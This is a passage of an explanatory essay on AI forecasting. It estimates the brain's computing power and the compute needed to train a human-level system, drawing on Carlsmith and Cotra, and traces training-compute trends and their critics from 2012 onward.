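Each neuron also has to "decide" when to fire. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor cost. But if the model has to check every neuron a thousand times a second, while a typical synapse gets a spike once a second or less, the two costs are similar. Carlsmith's figures for several models of a neuron, multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons, are:

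| Model of a neuron | Computation per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit in an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP per millisecond | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, a classic model of the currents in a neuron | 120 FLOP every 0.1 millisecond | About 10¹⁷ |
| A deep network trained to imitate one detailed neuron model | 10 million FLOP per millisecond | About 10²¹ |

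Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than enough, and expects many computational neuroscientists to agree. The last row is the best evidence he found for a very high figure. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty came from that receptor's influence on the neuron's branches, or dendrites.

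This result shows that a neuron's behaviour can be hard to predict, but not that the brain uses all of that complexity. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does, even though predicting one may take a supercomputer. The researchers also thought that a smaller network might work. They proposed trying to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. This is a good test, because success would make the case for 10²¹ much stronger.

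Simple arithmetic also gives reason to doubt that dendrites multiply the required computation so much. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one non-linear operation, such as a threshold. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the threshold, that takes 1,010 FLOP. Now let ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own threshold before the neuron combines the results. The neuron can do more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the model has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, because an idle synapse needs no computation.

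Learning also requires computation, since experience changes the strength of synapses. Carlsmith is unsure how much, but many of the changes happen slowly, so a model can compute them less often. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little computation because they are mostly slower or less precise than spikes. These signals may still be essential to thinking.

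### Function, energy and communication

Carlsmith's functional method starts with the computing power a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, and *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's shorter account, does it again with newer programs. Deep networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, compared with Moravec's 10⁹. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, energy use or something else. Scaling up therefore gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain with the newer programs, and 10¹² to 10¹⁵ with Moravec's figure.

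Neither program does exactly what a retina does. Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. The deep networks capture more of this, though nobody has shown that they do it efficiently.

The visual cortex, which processes images, gives a lower starting figure. A network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, which would put the whole brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. But the visual cortex does much more than sort pictures, and such networks make mistakes that people don't. If we guess that sorting pictures is 1% of its work, and that matching human reliability takes a hundred times more computation,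 the estimate rises 10,000-fold, to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Physics provides an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

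If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 10²² operations a second. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because a computation can in theory avoid erasing information, but several of the experts he consulted were confident in the limit. The true figure is probably far lower. One study he cites found that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy. If that is true of the whole brain, the brain handles roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second, although a bit is not the same as a FLOP.

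The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections a second. On a standard test, the few computers it examined made about 1.7 billion crossings a second for every 10¹² FLOP/s of processing speed. A computer with the brain's communication speed would therefore have about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This assumes that brains balance calculation and communication as those computers do. Brains may well do more communication for each calculation, which would make the estimate too high. Carlsmith had not checked the method in detail.

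Overall, he concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most published estimates based on spike counts share the same basic assumption about how much computation a spike represents. If that assumption is wrong, so are all of those estimates. The functional estimates can give almost any figure, depending on the program and the scaling factor. Only the energy limit avoids assumptions about how neurons compute, and it is nearly seven orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central figure.

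### The case for 10²⁰ and the case for 10¹⁴

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give a much higher estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. They treat this as the best available guide to what an AI would need to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they put the chance of such an AI by 2043 at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics.

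At the H100 prices used above, that much hardware costs about $100,000 to $1 million an hour, while their target is $25 an hour. They estimated that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected its cost-efficiency to improve by at most a factor of 100 in 15 years. That works out to at most a factor of 1.36 a year, a little slower than the factor of 1.49 a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

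They do not assume that AI must work like a brain. It might need less computation than the brain because evolution had to work within limits that engineers don't face, or more because early versions of any technology are inefficient. They give an 80% chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's figure in either direction. Hardware falls short of the brain's figure by a factor of 100,000, so even after a 100-fold improvement, the software would have to need a thousand times less computation than they think the brain performs. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the chance of this is about 17%, close to their own estimate of 16%.

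Their result depends heavily on their estimate of the brain's computing power. If that estimate were 10¹⁵ instead of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ and nothing else changed, the same bell curve would give a chance of about 74% to 83% that running the AI becomes cheap enough, and their overall probability would rise from 0.4% to about 2%. Their 46% chance of building enough chips and power plants should also increase, because a less demanding AI would need fewer of both, so the overall probability would rise somewhat further.

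Other people think that even 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too high. At the low end of Carlsmith's count, the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive a spike every ten seconds, and each spike counts as one FLOP, which gives a total of 10¹³ FLOP/s. They also argue that a program doesn't have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, or it can get the same answer with vastly more work by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. An estimate based on simulating neurons may overstate the computation needed in the same way. On this view, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what two RTX 4080 gaming cards provide, is a generous estimate.

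Some biological evidence suggests that a program could do a neuron's job with less computation than simulating the neuron would take. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and Carlsmith reports that complicated electrical processes inside it seem to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program can do those operations directly. But neuroscientists can suggest this shortcut only because they know what the neuron is for. They don't know this for most of the brain, so nobody can say how much computation such shortcuts would save. Carlsmith finds the reasons to go below his range of estimates more convincing than the reasons to go above it. The reasons to go below include that neurons are noisy, that they often duplicate one another's work, and that evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

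The disagreement is about how many FLOP to count for each spike. The brain sends 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's total implies 100,000 to 100 million FLOP per spike. Carlsmith uses 1 to 100, and the low estimate uses one or less.

They also differ on how good the software will be. Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough with the right program. The argument for 10¹⁴ assumes that engineers will find a program that does the brain's work without imitating its parts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast real systems by a certain date, so they have to allow for inefficient programs. A well-designed program could therefore run on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s even if the first working one needs a thousand times more.

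Language models provide a partial test of these estimates. By Epoch AI's estimates, described earlier, GPT-5 needs roughly 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s to keep pace with human thought, which is at least 200 times less than Carlsmith's figure and at least 20 million times less than 10²⁰. Yet it writes working software and answers difficult questions, which is strong evidence that much skilled mental work needs far less than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. GPT-5's performance is weaker evidence about the rest of what people do, because it could do only part of most jobs, and on some tasks it used many more tokens than a person would.

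### When the hardware costs less than a worker

The AI Impacts calculation from 2017, which served earlier to illustrate how long a gap lasts, took its brain figure from the communication method. AI Impacts used 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Dividing this by its price limit of $2.6 million gives the price-performance that hardware has to reach:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Required FLOP/s per dollar | 4 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
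| FLOP/s per dollar available in 2017 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Yearly growth in FLOP/s per dollar | 16% | 78% |

The best case combines the lowest requirement with the cheapest hardware, and the worst case does the opposite. With growth at 16% a year, this produces the range given earlier, from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future:

ln(4 × 10⁹ ÷ 3 × 10¹⁰) ÷ ln(1.16) ≈ −14 years

ln(1.3 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3 × 10⁸) ÷ ln(1.16) ≈ 41 years

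These extremes assume that every input is at the end of its range at once. When AI Impacts used full probability distributions instead, it got −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 years with a much wider range of brain estimates. Giving the narrower version 60% of the weight, it estimated a 30% chance that such hardware already existed in 2017, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later.

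At its 2025 price, an H100 provides about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, nearly ten times the low requirement and about a third of the high one. If price-performance keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, hardware will meet the high requirement around 2028.

Other estimates of the brain's computing power change the date a great deal. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip is enough, and its $26,000 price is a hundredth of the price limit. At 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, the hardware costs 1,000 to 10,000 times the limit, and closing the gap at the same growth rate would take another 17 to 23 years.

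### Converting chips into brains

Suppose the world has AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, their combined peak speed is 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Dividing this by the speed of one brain gives the number of brains:

| FLOP/s per brain | Where the figure comes from | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | The argument that programs need not imitate neurons | 200 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's figure that is more likely than not enough | 20 million |
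| 10¹⁷ | The top of the range he finds plausible | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | The 2008 estimate for simulating individual spikes | 20,000 |
| 10²⁰ | The low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate | 200 |
| 10²¹ | The high end of their estimate | 20 |

Twenty million brains working around the clock could put in as many hours as 84 million people working 40 hours a week, while twenty brains would make no difference to the economy. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, as they often do in large training runs, every number in the last column falls by 60%, which is a small change compared with the ten-million-fold range.

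Memory could matter more than processing speed. Carlsmith's figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can access it fast enough. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. If a brain needs one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, as Moravec assumed, storing one brain takes 1,250 H100s, and 20 million H100s could hold only 16,000 different brains. Identical copies could share one set of stored connections, as many users share one language model, but copies that each learned from their own experience could not share everything. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

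An AI may not need a byte per synapse or a FLOP per spike. The brain shows that some design can do everything a person does with a certain amount of computation and memory. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to reproduce that design, a single H100 is fast enough to run a human-level program, though memory could still be an obstacle. But someone with an H100 would still need the program, and we can't infer from the brain's computing power how to write it or how much computation it would take to train one.

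The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, simulating all of them takes about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, a speed the fastest supercomputers had already reached by 1986. Yet as of 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models could reproduce some specific behaviours. For almost forty years the obstacle has been finding out what each neuron does, and faster computers alone could not remove it.

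## The surge in training compute after 2012 and forecasts that it would soon end

In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, in less than a week on two gaming graphics chips (GPUs). Five years later the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, with about 300,000 times as much compute. Chips improved far less in that time, by about sevenfold if they followed Moore's law, the observation that a chip's computing power doubles about every two years.

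### Tenfold a year

These figures come from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of 15 well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations in a network's design. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that they ran at about a third of peak speed. For AlexNet this gives

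2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Counting the operations directly gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold increase.

In the best fit to the data, training compute doubled every 3.4 months (3.5 in the first version), or grew about tenfold a year. OpenAI later added learning systems from 1959 to 2012 and found that their training compute doubled about every two years. This finding and Moravec's claim that AI programs were stuck at 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 can both be true, even though doubling every two years for thirty years is a 33,000-fold increase. Moravec described the computer available to a typical AI program, while OpenAI chose prominent results, and researchers can also raise training compute by running the same machine for longer.

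After 2012, training compute grew mainly because researchers used more chips. Until 2014, most of the results in OpenAI's data used one to eight GPUs, and for the next two years most used 10 to 100. Researchers then found ways to divide the work among many more chips, for example by processing huge batches of examples at once, and Google built its own AI chips, called TPUs. In December 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used 5,064 chips, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI thought the main causes of the growth were this parallel computing and researchers' willingness to pay for it, though better hardware also helped.

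OpenAI thought training compute could keep growing for several more years, because the largest training runs used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology.

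### When the money would run out

The growth in training compute depended on rising spending, so it would have to slow when nobody could afford the next increase. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when that would happen. Training compute was growing tenfold about every year, but the price of a given amount of compute took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. Spending had to cover the difference, so Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

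Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. As the most a company could spend on one experiment he took $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times as much, or 3.3 powers of ten:

3.3 × 1.1 to 1.4 years ≈ 3.6 to 4.6 years

If the US government spent $200 billion, or 1% of the country's yearly output, the same share as at the peak of the Manhattan Project, the trend would last five or six years. If new chips made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, it could last about ten. Carey mistook 0.97 years per tenfold increase for 0.97 tenfold increases per year, so all these periods are a few months too long.

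An often-repeated limit of 2.5 more years on the surge comes from *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019. The post starts from Carey's estimate for companies and subtracts the year and a half that had passed since AlphaGo Zero. Carey meant his figures as upper bounds, since companies could lose interest well before they ran out of money.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They used the price of renting Google's chips and extended OpenAI's trend line:

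| When the largest run would reach this cost | Cost | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | Finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | Everything the United States produces in a year |

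Cheaper chips would hardly change these dates. When the compute used doubles every 3.4 months, halving its price delays each date by only 3.4 months. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would exceed US output by May 2027.

Lohn and Musser reached a similar date from the supply of chips. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. At the end of 2025, a single training run on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The estimate was rough, but ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year.

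Lohn and Musser also expected communication between chips to become a problem. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers had to split them up. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, occupied 280 GPUs, and the whole training run used 4,480. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which causes congestion in large clusters. Lohn and Musser called this arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

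They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms and on systems designed for particular applications. They gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which took a few weeks to train on 16 TPUs.

### What had all that compute achieved?

Many people took OpenAI's analysis as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (revised in 2019), argued that it could just as easily mean such AI was further away. People already knew roughly what AI systems could do. If those systems had used far more compute than anyone realised, each increase in compute had achieved less than people thought. The growth in compute was also less sustainable than people had assumed, so if compute was the main cause of progress,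 progress would slow down soon, and AI would be less impressive at that point than expected.

Moore's law alone would have increased training compute sevenfold after 2012, which is 2.8 doublings, but the actual increase was 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings. Anyone who had credited AI progress over that period to Moore's law would have to conclude that each doubling produced less than a sixth as much progress as they had thought. Garfinkel noted that in other sciences, such as drug development, people usually treat rapidly growing inputs as a bad sign.

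*On AI and Compute* objects that nobody could measure progress in AI precisely. If a system used more compute than expected, its algorithms might have been worse than people had thought, or the system might have been more capable. This is a fair point about measurement uncertainty, but it gives no reason to think that people had underestimated AI.

Garfinkel himself described a better reply, which is that some amount of compute may be enough to train a system with human abilities. Faster growth would then reach that threshold sooner, however little each earlier doubling achieved. Carey calculated that a brain running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 18 years would perform about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the trend would reach that total within three and a half years, or by about the start of 2022. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could show both that such a threshold was the right one and that reaching it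 would be nearly enough.

### The record after 2018

The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. A 2021 post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas on the old trend it would have doubled about ten times. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, compared with OpenAI's estimate of about 1.6 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero.

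AlphaGo Zero was an unusual case, though, because most of its compute went into playing games against itself to produce training data. Including it makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate. But the early surge does not depend on AlphaGo Zero. In 2016 Google's translation system GNMT took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier. That is nearly elevenfold growth a year.

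In 2024, Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest when they came out. It found that growth in training compute slowed after about 2018 to 4.2-fold a year, or 3.3-fold if AlphaGo Zero and a related program are included. Epoch recommended four- to fivefold a year as a summary of recent growth. It tentatively suggested that researchers could expand early experiments quickly because these were small compared with the hardware already available, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. This explanation fits the change from a few GPUs to thousands.

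The table compares the later record with OpenAI's trend. The trend figures start from the value Lohn and Musser read off the trend line at GPT-3's release and double every 3.4 months.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | On OpenAI's trend (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6-fold |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 60-fold |
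| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 80-fold |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ | 200-fold |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 900-fold |

The critics were right that tenfold annual growth could not last. At the H100 price and running speed assumed earlier, a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use up over $300 billion worth of chips. Brockman's forecast was much too high. Tenfold growth every year for five years is a 100,000-fold increase, but GPT-4, released more than five years after AlphaGo Zero, used only about 130 times as much compute as OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

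But four- or fivefold annual growth is still very fast, and the critics did not expect it to last. Training compute grew an average of 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Lohn and Musser expected developers to turn from training ever larger models to adapting existing ones, and suggested that this was why GPT-4 was taking so long. They estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 appeared 14 months after their report and used about half that much compute. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* still describes demand for the largest models as slowing.

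Slower growth also delays the point at which training runs become unaffordable. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would take 8.7 years to rise from $10 million to Carey's $20 billion, about twice as long as he calculated. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* extends a slower trend and projects that the most expensive run will pass $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062, whereas Carey's calculation put a $200 billion run in about 2023.

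Developers also increased training compute without buying proportionally more chips, by training for longer and using faster chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in the largest runs has grown 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Communication between chips did not stop clusters from growing. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, nearly four times as many chips as Megatron-Turing NLG used.

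The sceptics also underestimated how much companies would invest. *On AI and Compute* suggested that firms might keep their research budgets roughly constant, so AI would have to displace other research. By 2026 a single data centre, built for Anthropic by Amazon in New Carlisle, had capital costs of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is more than either Amazon or Google spent on research and development in 2017. A data centre serves many training runs and users over several years, so this figure does not show that Carey's limit on a single experiment was too low. By the earlier estimate, Grok 4's final run used up about $330 million worth of chips, a sixtieth of Carey's limit.

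Grok 4 also came close to Carey's figure for 18 years of brain activity, about three and a half years later than the old trend implied. Garfinkel correctly expected the growth of compute to slow, but AI progress did not become underwhelming. GPT-3 could already write passable code and news articles that people mistook for human work. Epoch estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from making them larger and training them on more data.

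### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* was the period's best-known argument for relying on compute. Albanie connects it with his experience at Oxford. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), wrote that building in human knowledge helped at first and was satisfying, but that progress eventually stalled. He expected two methods to win by using more computation: search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning.

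Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Speech researchers had written rules about words and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that learned from recordings did better. His explanation was that researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same, while computation keeps getting cheaper. Methods that use extra compute well therefore gain a growing advantage.

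DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned to play Go partly from 160,000 games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and needed about 2.5 million games against itself to overtake the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Carey notes that the original needed roughly a tenth as many games. Learning from human games saved a lot of computation, but DeepMind had enough computing power to do without them and got a stronger player.

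Ideas still matter under Sutton's lesson, because people had to invent the methods that use compute well, and they often did so on small machines. OpenAI estimated that training the 2017 transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 20,000 times less than its estimate for AlphaGo Zero. A laboratory without a huge budget could have run that experiment, but it could not have trained GPT-3. The lesson is easier to apply in hindsight, because researchers choosing between two new methods often don't know which one will keep improving with more compute.

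*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gives another reason for caution. Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than competing ideas. Researchers had worked out the main ingredients of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but general-purpose processors ran them slowly. The networks became practical when researchers began using GPUs, chips developed for video games. In Hooker's example, a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

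The transformer benefited in the same way, because it can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits GPUs. Earlier language networks had to process words in order, which left much of the chip idle. An idea that needs irregular calculations, or that leaves most of its parts inactive at any moment as the brain does, is at a disadvantage. Researchers may reject it after a slow first trial, and chip makers then have little reason to build hardware for it. Hooker worried that increasingly specialised AI chips would make such ideas even more expensive to explore.

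This weakens one inference from Sutton's examples. They show that methods suited to the available computers kept outperforming others as those computers got cheaper, but they can't show how much compute a neglected method would have needed on hardware designed for it. The training record since 2012 therefore measures how much compute neural networks need to get results on GPUs and similar chips. Some other approach might need far less, but researchers have had much less opportunity to find it.

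## How much computation it takes to train a human-level system

If the brain's computing speed is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a single $26,000 chip is fast enough to run a program with human abilities. But neural networks get their abilities from training, which takes as much computation as running the system for a very long time. A chip that only matches the brain's speed would need decades to give a network as much practice as a person gets. Moravec based his dates on the price of the computer inside the finished robot, but since 2020 many forecasters have based theirs on the computation needed for training.

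The best-known estimate of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. Nobody had trained one, so she took several starting points, or anchors, from biology. When she announced the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

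### One human lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does between birth and the age of about 32, when Cotra supposed that people reach their peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

At the H100 price and running speed used earlier, that is about $670,000 worth of chips. It would have cost about $10 million at Cotra's 2020 prices. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, had already taken a tenth as much compute to train.

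Cotra thought a network would need far more than this. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or 100 of these lifetimes. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. Cotra multiplied the anchor by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", for a median of 10²⁷ FLOP.

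She then reduced the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since a company that could have trained a transformative system for a few million dollars would presumably have done it. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and made gradually smaller reductions up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

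The market argument depends on companies recognising a good investment, but their later spending suggests that they had not. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train. Five years later, the largest training runs cost hundreds of times as much, which big technology companies could already have afforded in 2020.

### A network as powerful as a brain

Cotra put most weight on what she called the neural network anchors. They start from the size of the finished system and use the behaviour of existing networks to work out how much training it needs:

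training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to handle as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she guessed that the networks of 2020 were less efficient than brains. She used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

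Cotra assumed that D, the number of data points, grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

H is the effective horizon, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. A model learning to run a company might have to wait months for a result, and the developer pays for all the computation it does in the meantime. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10¹³ data points, the requirement is

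10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with typical values of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. The median training requirements are 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP respectively, so the long-horizon requirement is ten million times the short-horizon one.

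The case for long horizons starts from the fact that people learn from far fewer examples than standard training needs. An AI that can take over any job, or do original research, probably has to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. Animals evolved this ability over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes as long as a generation to find out which of two models learns better, each data point requires a huge amount of computation.

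Cotra's example was a model that can master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumed an hour of play per data point and a model size between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million in 2020. She was not surprised that nobody had produced such a model, since it would not be particularly valuable.

Several things can also shorten the horizon. Human judges can reward a promising step without waiting for the final result, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples once the model has mastered the difficult short-term skills. OpenAI trained a program to play the game Dota with a horizon of about two minutes, and it won games that last twenty minutes, mostly through very good short-range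 tactics.

### Genomes and evolution

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. Cotra's genome anchor therefore keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon, but has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Its median estimate of training computation is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

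She doubted that anyone could soon design such a network, because it would have to do millions of operations with each parameter, while ordinary networks do between one and a hundred. Under this hypothesis, the video-game learner should also have cost less than $3 million, yet nobody had built one. She gave more weight to the genome as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training must involve long horizons.

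The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra put their appearance about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She guessed that the average ancestor had a brain like a nematode worm's, which does about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Leaving out larger animals makes less difference than one might expect, because by the same figures all the humans alive in 2020 together did slightly less computation than all the nematodes.

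A deliberate search should be able to outperform natural selection. The number of animals alive at once depended on food and space rather than on how many were useful for the search, and animals often survived by luck. By these figures, AlphaStar's whole training used as much computation as evolution did in a hundredth of a second, but AlphaStar was much more capable than the first animals with neurons. Cotra gave a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough to train a human-level system.

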